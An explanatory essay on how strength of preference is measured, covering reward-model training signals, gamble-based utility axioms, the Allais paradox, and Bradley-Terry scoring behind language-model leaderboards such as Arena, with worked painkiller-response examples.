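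Response speed was a poor guide to the strength of a preference in a test on text. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to give larger score differences to pairs where the preference seemed stronger. This required only knowing which of two preferences was stronger, not by how much. In simulations where they generated response times from known utilities, their method matched ordinary training on comparisons while using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. For the test on text, they used MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements of each pair of responses, drawn from a pool of 227 crowdworkers.

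| Evidence of strength | Score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 52.6% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Worker's own report of a slight or clear preference | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four workers | 55.6% |

The small gain from the workers' own reports was not statistically significant. Response times were closely related to text length but had almost no relation to how much workers agreed. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the timings were uninformative partly because they included time spent on other questions about the same pair.

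Agreement among workers helped the most, but it doesn't measure how strongly any one person prefers a response. The agreement score gave a clear preference twice the weight of a slight one, so four workers who slightly prefer one response produce the same score as three who clearly prefer it and one who clearly prefers the other. Although agreement is useful for training, the result doesn't show that the reward model learned anyone's interval scale.

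### Gerasimou's ordinal intensities

Paul Samuelson raised a different objection in 1938. Even if people can compare differences, he saw no reason why their comparisons should satisfy concatenation, as lengths along a straight line must. He called this requirement an "arbitrary restriction".

Gerasimou adds that an interval scale is implausibly precise, because it implies that someone prefers a to b exactly r times as much as c to d. This is less convincing as an objection to the procedure, since a scale can be more precise than any single judgement used to build it. Nobody can tell by looking that one table is 2.37 times as long as another, but we can find out by counting how many times a short rod fits along each. But this analogy depends on concatenation, so Samuelson's objection still needs an answer.

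Gerasimou's model gives a number to each pair of options instead of each option. The number s(a, b) is higher when the preference for a over b is stronger, and s(b, a) = −s(a, b). If someone prefers a to b and b to c, their preference for a over c must be at least as strong as each of the other two, but s(a, c) need not equal s(a, b) + s(b, c).

One of his examples has four options, which we rename W, X, Y and Z from best to worst. Someone ranks her six pairwise preferences by strength, and we number them from 6 (strongest) to 1 (weakest).

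| W over Z | X over Z | W over Y | W over X | X over Y | Y over Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No utility function on the options can reproduce this ranking. The step between W and X is larger than the step between X and Y, which is larger than the step between Y and Z. If these were differences in utility, the first two steps together would exceed the last two together, so her preference for W over Y would be stronger than her preference for X over Z, but she reports the opposite. Yet her ranking is complete and transitive, and Gerasimou considers it perfectly reasonable.

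His computer counts show how many such rankings the utility-difference model leaves out. The counts below allow ties.

| Number of options | Rankings that fit differences in utility | Rankings that fit Gerasimou's model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 37 |
| 4 | 723 | 3,903 |
| 5 | 63,721 | 5,230,801 |

With five options, only about 1 per cent of the rankings his model allows also fit differences in utility, or about 15 per cent if we exclude ties. These are shares of the logically possible rankings, so they don't measure how often people have such preferences. If most people's judgements nearly satisfy concatenation, the utility-difference model could still be a good approximation.

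The numbers in Gerasimou's model are only ordinal. We can cube all six in the example without losing any information, but we can't meaningfully average them. Going from Z to W directly is an improvement of 6, but going through X gives 5 + 3 = 8, and going through Y gives 1 + 4 = 5. W is therefore not better than Z by a single amount that we could add to other improvements. For the same reason, if someone's preference for B over C is stronger than their preference for A over B, we can't conclude from this model that always getting B is better on average than getting A or C equally often.

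### Asking which pair is easier to compare

Researchers who train robots from human judgements often show people two recordings of a robot's behaviour and ask which is better. People find this hard to answer when the recordings are very similar. *DAPPER* (2025) therefore takes the two recordings from different policies (the trained controllers that choose the robot's actions) instead of from two runs of the same policy.

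*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses "distinguishability queries", which let a person skip the harder of two comparisons. She sees two pairs of behaviours, chooses the pair that is easier to tell apart, and says which behaviour she prefers in that pair.

Suppose a person prefers a to b and finds that pair easier to compare than c and d. If pairs are easier to compare when the difference in utility is larger, then u(a) − u(b) is at least as large as the difference in utility between c and d, whichever of those two the person prefers. An ordinary choice between a and b would show only which one the person prefers, but these answers also show how the two differences compare.

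Feng and colleagues tested the queries on tasks in which robots learn to move or handle objects. They report that their system learned faster than previous methods and that its questions were easier to answer. The benefit was clearest in classical control tasks (standard problems of steering a simple physical system), where they say strength of preference matters most.

How well this would work for text depends on whether ease of comparison reflects strength of preference. Two copies of a painkiller answer that differ by one spelling mistake are easy to compare, even though the preference between them is slight. Two long answers with different doses may be hard to compare, because the reader must work out which dose is safe. Yet she would strongly prefer the safe answer once she knew. A distinguishability query would then record the spelling mistake as the larger difference.

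## Choices between gambles

A person's choices between gambles can show how far apart her options are, even if nobody asks her how strong her preferences are. In the painkiller example, the reader prefers A to B, and B to C, the dangerous answer. We offer her a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives her A with probability p and C otherwise. She takes the gamble if p is close enough to 1 and takes B if p is low, so we look for the p at which she is indifferent. Researchers call this procedure the standard gamble.

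Suppose she is indifferent when p is 0.9. If we set A at 1 and C at 0, B gets 0.9. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1944 that we can average numbers obtained this way, and they published a proof in 1947. According to *Preference*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had the basic idea in 1926, when he pointed out that choices under uncertainty reveal more about a utility function than the order of the outcomes.

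The reader's ranking of A, B and C isn't enough to work out whether she would prefer a model that always returns B or one that returns A or C equally often. We also need the 0.9 she gives B. The second model is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 to her, so she would prefer the first. Someone with the same ranking who was indifferent at p = 0.3 would prefer the second.

With this number, we can also settle a case that we could not settle with a single comparison of differences. If the erratic model returns A three times out of four, it is worth 0.75, which is less than 0.9. She would prefer the erratic model only if it returned A more than nine times out of ten.

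### The four axioms

In this theory a gamble is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. An outcome that is certain counts as a gamble too, and so does a language model whose answers to a prompt vary. We write pL + (1 − p)N for a gamble that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise, where L and N may themselves be gambles.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
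|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, she likes at least one as much as the other | Every choice we offer her has an answer |
| Transitivity | If she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N | All gambles and certain outcomes fall into one order |
| Continuity | If she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, some p makes her indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N | Every outcome between the best and the worst gets a number |
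| Independence | She likes L at least as much as M exactly when she likes pL + (1 − p)N at least as much as pM + (1 − p)N, for every N and every p above 0 | We can replace part of a gamble with something she likes equally well |

Completeness and transitivity are the conditions for an ordinary ranking, applied to gambles. Continuity fails for a reader who would refuse any chance of a dangerous answer, however small, when she could have B. No probability p of getting A below 1 makes her indifferent between the gamble and B, and p = 1 gives her A, which she prefers to B. A single scale of ordinary numbers cannot represent her preferences, for much the same reason that it cannot represent preferences that violate the Archimedean axiom. People who say they would never accept such a risk may still accept a very small chance of death for a small gain, as when they drive to the shops.

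Suppose we toss a coin. If it lands tails, the reader gets a response that sends her to a pharmacist. If it lands heads, she gets either B or the gamble with a 90 per cent chance of A, whichever she chose before the toss. She was indifferent between B and the gamble on their own, so independence requires her to be indifferent between them here too.

### Why the numbers can be averaged

Suppose a model returns A 20 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent and C 30 per cent. The reader likes B as much as a 90 per cent chance of A with a 10 per cent chance of C, so by independence we can replace B with that gamble. The total chance of A is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, so she likes the model as much as a 65 per cent chance of A with a 35 per cent chance of C. The model's average utility is also 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.65, because the two calculations are the same.

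In this way, we can reduce any gamble to a chance of the best outcome, A, by finding a standard gamble for each of its outcomes. We still have to show that she prefers a larger chance of A to a smaller one. Suppose one gamble gives a 65 per cent chance of A, another gives a 60 per cent chance, and both otherwise give C. Both gambles include a 60 per cent chance of A and a 35 per cent chance of C, so they differ only in the last 5 per cent, where the first gives A and the second gives C. By independence, she prefers the first gamble because she prefers A to C. She therefore ranks all gambles by their average utility, usually called expected utility.

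The proof treats a gamble between gambles as identical to a single gamble with the same overall chances, so it cannot account for someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that their theory could not express a separate pleasure in gambling without contradiction.

The numbers are fixed except for their zero and unit, which we set by choosing values for A and C. Her indifference then requires u(B) = 0.9u(A) + 0.1u(C). If A is 100 and C is 20, B must be 92. The step from C to B is nine times the step from B to A, as it was on the original scale.

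However, as Baccelli and Mongin (2016) explain in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, the scale is an interval scale only if we require the utility of a gamble to be the average of the utilities of its outcomes. Her preferences alone don't require this. If we squared every gamble's expected utility, so that 0.65 became 0.4225 and 0.9 became 0.81, the gambles would stay in the same order. Many people in the post-war debate missed this point, which also applies to scales built from judgements of difference or from trade-offs.

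### Whether 90 per cent means 90 per cent

The standard gamble also assumes that the reader takes the stated probability at face value. Patrick Suppes doubted that people do, and he preferred Ramsey's approach, which needs no stated probabilities. Ramsey looked for an event such that, if a person gets one prize when it happens and another when it doesn't, she doesn't mind if the prizes are swapped, whatever they are. She must then think the event is as likely to happen as not, so a researcher can use it to build even gambles.

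Donald Davidson, Suppes and Sidney Siegel had trouble finding such an event for an experiment they published in 1957. Baccelli and Mongin recount that the subjects seemed to care whether a fair coin landed heads or tails, and whether a die came up odd or even. The experimenters eventually used a die with one of two nonsense syllables, ZEJ or ZOJ, on each face. They measured the utility of winning or losing a few cents with it, but Suppes later accepted that the data were inconclusive about whether people maximise expected utility.

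### Attitude to risk or strength of preference

Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging utilities in 1738, long before the axioms. He also proposed that money has diminishing marginal utility, which explains why someone might refuse an even chance of winning or losing 100 coins, since the loss would take away more utility than the gain would add. Bernoulli's utility function describes how much the person values each coin and also predicts which bets she will accept. After 1944 economists disagreed about whether von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers do both.

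Choices between gambles seem to reveal strength of preference, because the algebra that led from a judgement of strength to a comparison of averages also works backwards. If the reader takes B over an even chance of A or C, we can rearrange the inequality to get u(B) − u(C) > u(A) − u(B). This appears to show that she prefers B to C more than she prefers A to B. Baccelli and Mongin report that many people in the debate read it this way. Suppes and two colleagues wrote in 1955 that such axioms suggest simple procedures for testing "degrees of preference".

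Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that rearranging a formula cannot give it a meaning that the axioms lack. The axioms concern only which gambles she prefers. She might take B because the step from C to B matters more to her or because she dislikes leaving the result to chance, and we would observe the same choice either way. Baccelli and Mongin find this argument powerful and say that the stronger reading needs further axioms. They think better evidence comes from choices between improvements, such as replacing one or the other of two responses.

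*Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives conditions that would justify the stronger reading. One is that the strength of her preference between two options, given that a coin lands heads, doesn't depend on what both would give her if it landed tails. But this condition is about strength of preference, so we can't test it by observing only which gambles she chooses.

Daniel Ellsberg in 1954 and William Baumol in 1958 also distinguished the number that predicts choices under risk from the older economists' measure of satisfaction. Baumol even wrote that in the older sense the index is "just an ordinal measure" (quoted on the economics website Econlib). Von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves written that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expected value it is legitimate to calculate. Misleading statements about their theory were still appearing when Fishburn went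 back to the original passages in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern* (1989).

*Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2005) reports that most economists came to agree with Ellsberg and Baumol. It lists a few dissenters, including John Harsanyi, who used such numbers in a theorem about adding up people's preferences.

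A cautious reader's direct comparisons of outputs may not predict her choices between gambles. Suppose she reports that the step from C to B is four times the step from B to A. This puts B at 0.8, although her standard gamble put it at 0.9. She is then offered a choice between B and a model that returns A 85 times in 100 and C otherwise. If her reported differences determined her choice, she would take the model, because 0.85 is more than 0.8. Instead she takes B, as her standard gamble predicts.

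So Ellsberg and Baumol are right that the 0.9 predicts her choice. But it would make the lower step nine times as large as the upper one, and she said it was four times as large. Anyone who treats the two measures as the same has to explain the disagreement. They could say that she has misjudged her own preferences, or that a report of strength means nothing unless she would act on it. The second answer makes their view true by definition, because "strength of preference" then means whatever the gambles show.

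A better explanation is that she may not give a 90 per cent chance its full weight. If that chance counts for only 0.8 in her decision, the gamble and B are both worth 0.8 to her, and her two answers agree.

### An experiment with money

Abdellaoui and colleagues tested this explanation on economics students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, France. They analysed the answers of 47 students to questions about imaginary sums of money.

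In one task, the students compared changes in money without any gambling. For example, they might say whether a change from 5,000 francs to 6,800 or one from 6,800 to 14,800 was more important to them. The researchers adjusted the last amount to find changes that seemed equal, and used these to build a scale of six equal steps.

In a second task, they built the steps from gambles. They looked for an amount t such that a student found a one-third chance of t, with 1,000 francs otherwise, as good as a one-third chance of 5,000, with 2,000 otherwise. They then put t in place of the 5,000 and repeated the question. Each increase makes up for the same drop from 2,000 to 1,000 francs in the other two-thirds of cases, so all the increases have equal value. This is the method of trade-offs between attributes again, with the two branches of the gamble as the attributes. Because the probabilities never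 change, the result doesn't depend on how much weight the student gives them.

For 34 of the students, the researchers also found the certain amount that the student considered as good as a gamble paying the top sum on the student's scale (about 26,800 francs on average) with a one-third chance, and 5,000 francs otherwise. They did the same for a two-thirds chance of the top sum. If students maximise expected utility, those amounts have utilities of 1/3 and 2/3.

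| Method | Average amount with utility 1/3 | Average amount with utility 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes | 11,482 francs | 19,268 francs |
| Equal steps built from gambles | 11,002 francs | 18,023 francs |
| Certain amount equal to a one-third chance | 10,011 francs | |
| Certain amount equal to a two-thirds chance | | 13,329 francs |

The differences in the first column were not statistically significant. In the second, the certain amount of 13,329 francs is far below the other two amounts. One of those also came from gambles, so the students' choices between gambles were inconsistent, regardless of how they felt about the changes. Earlier researchers had found the same kind of shift when they varied the probabilities. In a 1983 study, results from different gambling methods differed from one another about as much as they differed from direct judgements of strength. It is therefore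 hard to attribute the disagreement between gambles and direct judgements to a special difference between risk and strength of preference.

Other experiments had found that people, on average, weight a one-third chance at about 1/3 but a two-thirds chance at only about 0.51. With this correction, 13,329 francs has a utility of 0.51. According to the equal steps built from gambles, about 14,500 francs has that utility, but the remaining difference was not statistically significant. After the correction, the utility functions from all four methods did not differ significantly.

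This result favours the view that utility is strength of preference, as long as one first corrects for how people weight probabilities. But the evidence is limited, because no real money depended on the answers, the probability weights came from other people, and with 34 students a real difference could easily go unnoticed. Abdellaoui and colleagues also tried a method in which students adjusted a probability until two gambles were equally good. Its results partly disagreed with those of the other methods, and the correction increased the disagreement. They suspect that asking people to match probabilities biases the answers. If so, the reader's 0.9 may be biased too, since she also had to name a probability.

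### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. The usual version has two choices, each of which we can picture as a draw of one ticket from 100.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: 1 million for certain | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First choice: the gamble | Nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
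| Second choice: 11% chance of 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice: 10% chance of 5 million | Nothing | 5 million | Nothing |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of 5 million in the second. No utility function fits both answers. Writing u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of 5 million, 1 million and nothing, the first answer means that

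u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), and so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

The second answer means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), and so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The table shows that these answers violate independence. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 give the same result whichever option a person takes, so they shouldn't affect her decision. The two choices are identical on the other 11 tickets, so she should choose the same way in both.

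### Norms and weaker axioms

Some defenders reply that the axioms describe how people should choose, whether or not people choose that way. Fishburn (1988) begins his critique of expected utility in *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* with this distinction. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory has a similar axiom, gave the usual answers when he first saw Allais's questions. After listing the prize that each lottery ticket would win under each option, he changed his second answer and decided that he had corrected a mistake.

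Savage's reason is a good one if "nothing" is the same outcome in both choices. But someone who draws ticket 1 after turning down a guaranteed million may feel regret that she wouldn't feel after losing a gamble she was unlikely to win. If we count "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome, her answers no longer violate independence, but we must also measure the utility of regret. And if we can always redescribe outcomes to fit the answers, no choice can count against the axiom.

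Treating the axioms as norms also helps little with measurement. When a student's answers to the one-third and two-thirds questions imply different utilities, the norm requires her to change at least one answer but doesn't determine which.

Other theorists have weakened independence to fit what people do. In rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin published in 1982, and in the later version of prospect theory, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a function w turns probabilities into weights. For a gamble that gives x with probability p and a worse outcome y otherwise, where neither is a loss, the value is

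w(p)u(x) + (1 − w(p))u(y).

With more than two outcomes, w applies to the chance of getting at least a certain amount. Suppose, using invented numbers, that chances of 10, 11 and 99 per cent have weights of 0.15, 0.16 and 0.95, and that nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2. In the first Allais choice, the 5 million gets a weight of 0.15 and the 1 million gets 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. The gamble is worth 0.15 × 1.2 + 0.80 × 1 = 0.98, which is less than the 1 for a certain million. In the second choice, the chance of 5 million is worth 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18, which is more than the 0.16 for the chance of 1 million. The usual answers to both choices follow because the weight falls by 0.05 when the chance drops from 100 to 99 per cent, but by only 0.01 when it drops from 11 to 10 per cent.

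This theory keeps independence only when changing the shared outcome doesn't alter how a person's results rank from best to worst. The ranking changes in Allais's choices because the shared outcome falls from 1 million, which is better than the gamble's worst result, to nothing, which is no better.

The utilities still form an interval scale, but a standard gamble alone no longer measures them. The painkiller reader is indifferent at 90 per cent, so B has the value w(0.9), which we can't calculate without knowing how she weights a 90 per cent chance. The method of equal steps doesn't require us to know the weights, because they cancel out, but it needs many finely graded outcomes, such as sums of money, and here there are only three responses about painkillers.

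## Repeated comparisons and the leaderboards built on them

Someone who repeatedly compares the same two responses won't always pick the same one. She may overlook an error one day and notice it the next. Several methods turn this inconsistency into a scale by assuming that it depends on how far apart the options are. A 55 to 45 split suggests a small gap, and a 95 to 5 split suggests a large one. Researchers rarely ask one person the same question 100 times. They usually pool votes from many people, which mixes each person's inconsistency with disagreement between people.

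### From frequencies to scores

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published the first such model in 1927. He supposed that a person's impression of an option varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around some average, and that she picks whichever option makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version, the impressions of X and Y vary independently and have the same standard deviation, s. The difference between them then follows a bell curve with standard deviation s√2, so

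P(X over Y) = Φ((μX − μY)/(s√2)),

where μX and μY are the average impressions, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. If she picks X 75 per cent of the time, z must be 0.67, and we have the distance between X and Y in units of s√2.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in 1952 that uses a slightly different curve and is easier to calculate with. Each option has a score θ, and

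P(X over Y) = 1/(1 + e^−(θX − θY)), or equivalently ln(odds of X over Y) = θX − θY.

Because differences in scores add, odds multiply. Suppose X beats Y 75 per cent of the time, and Y beats Z equally often. The odds in each case are 3 to 1, which corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. The odds of X over Z must then be 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. Thurstone's curve gives 91 per cent.

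Leaderboards usually restate these scores in the points that chess players use, which take their name from the physicist Arpad Elo. In that system a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, use the conversion

Elo = 1500 + (400/ln 10) × θ.

One unit of θ is therefore about 174 points, so a step of 1.10 is about 191. That puts X 191 points above Y and 382 above Z. These gaps don't depend on the 1500, which is arbitrary.

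Real votes never fit the formula exactly, so we look for the scores that make the observed votes as probable as possible. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, write out the quantity to maximise, the log-likelihood:

Σ [y ln P(i over j) + (1 − y) ln(1 − P(i over j))].

The sum runs over all the comparisons, and y is 1 if option i won and 0 if option j did. With only two options and 75 wins out of 100, it comes to 75 ln P + 25 ln(1 − P), which is highest when P is 0.75. With more options, the best scores make every option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number.

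If an option wins every comparison, the method can't give it a finite score, because raising the score always improves the fit. Kargi and Salinas subtract a small penalty for large scores, which keeps the scores finite.

### What the votes determine and what the curve adds

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, its scores form an interval scale, because only their zero and unit are arbitrary. For the model to be correct, each option must have a single score, and the chosen curve must correctly relate the difference between two scores to the probability that one option is preferred to the other.

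The statistician Leonard Savage gave a well-known counterexample to the single score. A child can't decide between a pony and a bicycle, and picks each half the time. Offered the same bicycle with or without a bell, the child takes the bell 99 times out of 100. Adding the bell would hardly change the child's choice between the bicycle and the pony. But if each option had one score, the bicycle with the bell would beat the pony 99 times out of 100, because the pony and the plain bicycle have equal scores. The child chooses the bell so reliably because the two bicycles are easy to compare, like two copies of an answer that differ by one spelling mistake.

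The assumption about the curve is less of a problem if there are enough options. In 1958 Gérard Debreu showed that choice probabilities can yield an interval scale without assuming a curve. His main condition is that if a person picks *a* over *b* at least as reliably as *c* over *d*, she also picks *a* over *c* at least as reliably as *b* over *d*. Differences between numbers behave this way, because we can add u(b) − u(c) to both sides of u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). He also required that if some options beat *a* 60 per cent of the time and others 80 per cent, there are options that beat it at every rate in between.

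When both conditions hold, there is a utility function on which a larger difference always goes with a more reliable choice, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary. The reasoning is like the earlier construction from judgements of strength, with "picks more reliably" replacing "prefers by more". We could look for a series of responses that each beat the one below 75 per cent of the time, and they would be equally spaced in utility whatever the curve. We could then learn about the curve from how often each response beats the one two places down. A rate of 90 per cent would favour Bradley and Terry's curve, and 91 per cent would favour Thurstone's.

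The options in the series have to be fairly close. Once a person picks one option over another every time, a wider gap can't raise the percentage, so all such gaps look equal.

With only a few options, the spacing between them depends partly on the curve used to convert win rates into distances. Suppose X beats Y 75 per cent of the time and Y beats Z 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the spacing under three curves, including a straight line on which each extra percentage point adds the same distance.

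| Curve | Step from Y to X | Step from Z to Y | Place of Y if Z is 0 and X is 1 | Prediction for X over Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1.10 | 2.94 | 0.73 | 98.3% |
| Thurstone | 0.67 | 1.64 | 0.71 | 99.0% |
| Straight line | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 120% |

The straight line is wrong here, because it predicts more than 100 per cent. But telling the other two curves' predictions apart, 98.3 and 99.0 per cent, would take more than a thousand comparisons of X with Z. If nobody has compared X with Z, all three curves fit the votes perfectly.

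### Consistency and importance

Suppose many readers compare the three painkiller responses. A, which is clear and correct, beats the misspelt B 95 per cent of the time, and B beats the dangerous C just as often. Both pairs have odds of 19 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry model spaces the responses equally, with about 512 points between neighbours. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, B is at 0.5.

The standard gamble put B at 0.9, and changing the curve wouldn't remove the disagreement, since any curve turns two equal percentages into two equal steps. The disagreement arises because the scale built from the votes measures how consistently readers choose one answer over another. Readers reliably pick A over B because spelling mistakes are easy to see and have no benefit, even if hardly anyone minds them much. The 5 per cent who pick C over B may have missed the wrong dose. The votes contain no information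 about what would happen to someone who followed the advice.

This can put the wrong language model on top. Suppose one model always returns B, and another returns A 60 per cent of the time and C 40 per cent. The erratic model wins 95 per cent of the comparisons in which it returns A and 5 per cent of those in which it returns C, so it wins 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59 per cent overall, which gives it a lead of about 63 points. By the reader's numbers from the gamble, the erratic model is worth 0.6 to her and the steady model is worth 0.9. The erratic model ranks higher even though it gives a dangerous dose four times in ten and she would much rather have the steady one.

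Defenders can fairly reply that the scores are meant to predict votes, and so should measure consistency. Suppose we keep the distance between A and C but divide it as the gamble does, with a tenth of it between A and B. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that A beats B 64 per cent of the time and B beats C 99.5 per cent of the time, when both figures should be 95 per cent. A company that wants to know which of two models its users will pick more often should use the vote scale and ignore the gamble.

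People also often waver because two options are close in value. When the options differ in only one respect, such as the brightness of two lamps, how consistently people choose one over the other may be a fair guide to how far apart the two are in value. But responses to a medical question differ in several respects, and some are much easier to notice than others.

### From a vote to a rank

Arena (2026), a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks language models by its visitors' votes. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes.

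In what Arena calls a battle, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the one she prefers, and the site then reveals the models' names (Arena, *How It Works*). A vote counts towards the rankings only if the visitor cast it before seeing the names (Arena, *FAQ*).

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that publicly available models typically have equal chances of appearing in a comparison, but that new and leading models may appear more often. A model joins the leaderboard once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

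Since May 2026 the site has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it converts into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in these votes. Visitors favoured the response on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for this inside the Bradley-Terry fit, by adding terms to the equation:

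ln(odds of i over j) = θi − θj + effect of position + effect of organisation.

The fit estimates these effects together with the scores, so appearing often on the left doesn't raise a model's score. Arena can also include a term for style features such as length. The scores then predict how people would vote if the two responses matched in style, rather than how they do vote. Arena discards votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns and counts a tie as half a win for each side.

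Arena says it converts θ to the published scores by multiplying by 400 and adding 1,000, a step it calls purely cosmetic. The scores match the chess rule only if θ is an exponent of 10. If θ is an exponent of e, a 400-point lead means odds of 2.7 to 1. Arena may then shift every score by the same amount to keep one reference model at a chosen value. Huang and colleagues give the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, fixed at 1,114.

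On the November leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. By the chess rule, that 7-point lead means Carbon would win 51 per cent of its battles against Argon. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, in fifteenth place with 1,493 points, would win about 45 per cent of its battles against the leader, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, would win about 22 per cent.

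Each score comes with a confidence interval, which shows how much the score might change with a different sample of visitors voting. Some leaderboards calculate intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the scores to many random resamples of the votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking code, uses a formula instead. In its sample output, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1,124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The square root of the variance is 3.29, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval of about 6.5 points either way.

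The last step turns scores and intervals into ranks. A model's raw rank is its place in the list of scores. Its rank spread runs from the best to the worst place it could plausibly have, and LMArena defines the two ends as follows:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

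The top four entries on one of Arena's leaderboards show how this works.

| Raw rank | Score | Interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,550 | 1,537 to 1,563 | 3,309 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 1,547 | 1,540 to 1,554 | 15,792 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 1,533 | 1,525 to 1,541 | 9,426 | 1 to 7 |
| 4 | 1,526 | 1,518 to 1,534 | 11,852 | 3 to 11 |

The leader has few votes and a wide interval. The intervals of the next two models reach above the leader's lower end of 1,537, so the leader's worst rank is 3. The fourth model's interval stops at 1,534, below the intervals of the top two, so its best rank is 3.

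LMArena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By this rule the first and fourth models are tied, because both spreads include third place, even though their intervals don't overlap. The site used to publish only the best rank in each spread, which favoured new models, because a model with few votes has a wide interval and therefore a high best rank.

These intervals allow for the luck of which votes came in. They don't allow for the possibility that no single scale fits the votes.

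### Cycles and uneven pairings

A leaderboard depends heavily on the single scale because most pairs of models have few votes. The 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard make 90,951 pairs, with only about 100 votes per pair on average, and a model that left the site before another arrived was never compared with it. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar leaderboard on which researchers vote on answers to scientific questions. It has 20,832 votes on 47 models, or about 19 per pair. In both cases, the fitted estimate of how one model would do against another comes largely from how each did against other models.

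That inference fails if the comparisons form a cycle. Suppose coding, medical and poetry prompts are equally common, and people rank three models from best to worst as X, Y, Z on coding, Y, Z, X on medicine and Z, X, Y on poetry. The rankings are consistent within each kind of prompt, but overall X beats Y two times out of three, Y beats Z two times out of three, and Z beats X two times out of three. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives X, Y and Z the same score. It therefore predicts a 50 per cent win rate for every pair, which is wrong each time, and the error can't be seen from the ranking.

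If some pairs meet more often than others, the scores depend on the schedule. If X and Y meet 900 times and the other two pairs meet 100 times each, with the same win rates as before, X scores 50 points above Z, and Z scores 50 points above Y. X ranks first even though it loses to Z two times out of three, because most of its comparisons are with Y, which it usually beats.

The University of Michigan (2025) reported a test of several rating systems on votes from Chatbot Arena and another dataset. The researchers fitted each system to some of the votes, compared its ranking with win rates in the rest, and checked whether the ranking was logically consistent with the pairwise results. The Bradley-Terry system could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results, especially when those numbers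 differed.

Arena reweights the votes when it fits its scores, and says this keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it sets. In the example, giving each pair equal weight would restore the three-way tie. But reweighting doesn't determine which models should be in the pool. If a developer added a near copy of Y, X would have another opponent that it usually beats and would rise above Z again.

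How common such circles are among real votes matters a great deal. People produce them, as most of Osborne and Rubinstein's respondents did when comparing holiday packages, and so do LLM judges. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2025 showing that a judge that prefers model B to the anchor, and the anchor to model A, doesn't always prefer B to A.

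### Comparing everything with one anchor

An anchor is a single model with which a benchmark compares all the others. Popular benchmarks such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use one because comparing every pair gets expensive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. Each LLM judge had to make about 16,500 judgements to compare the models with one anchor, and 173,250 to compare every pair.

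They ran the full set of comparisons with five judges, then used each of the 22 models in turn as the anchor to see how the ranking changed. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The figures below are for the judge DeepSeek-V3.

| Anchor | Agreement with the ranking from all pairs | Agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking |
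|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
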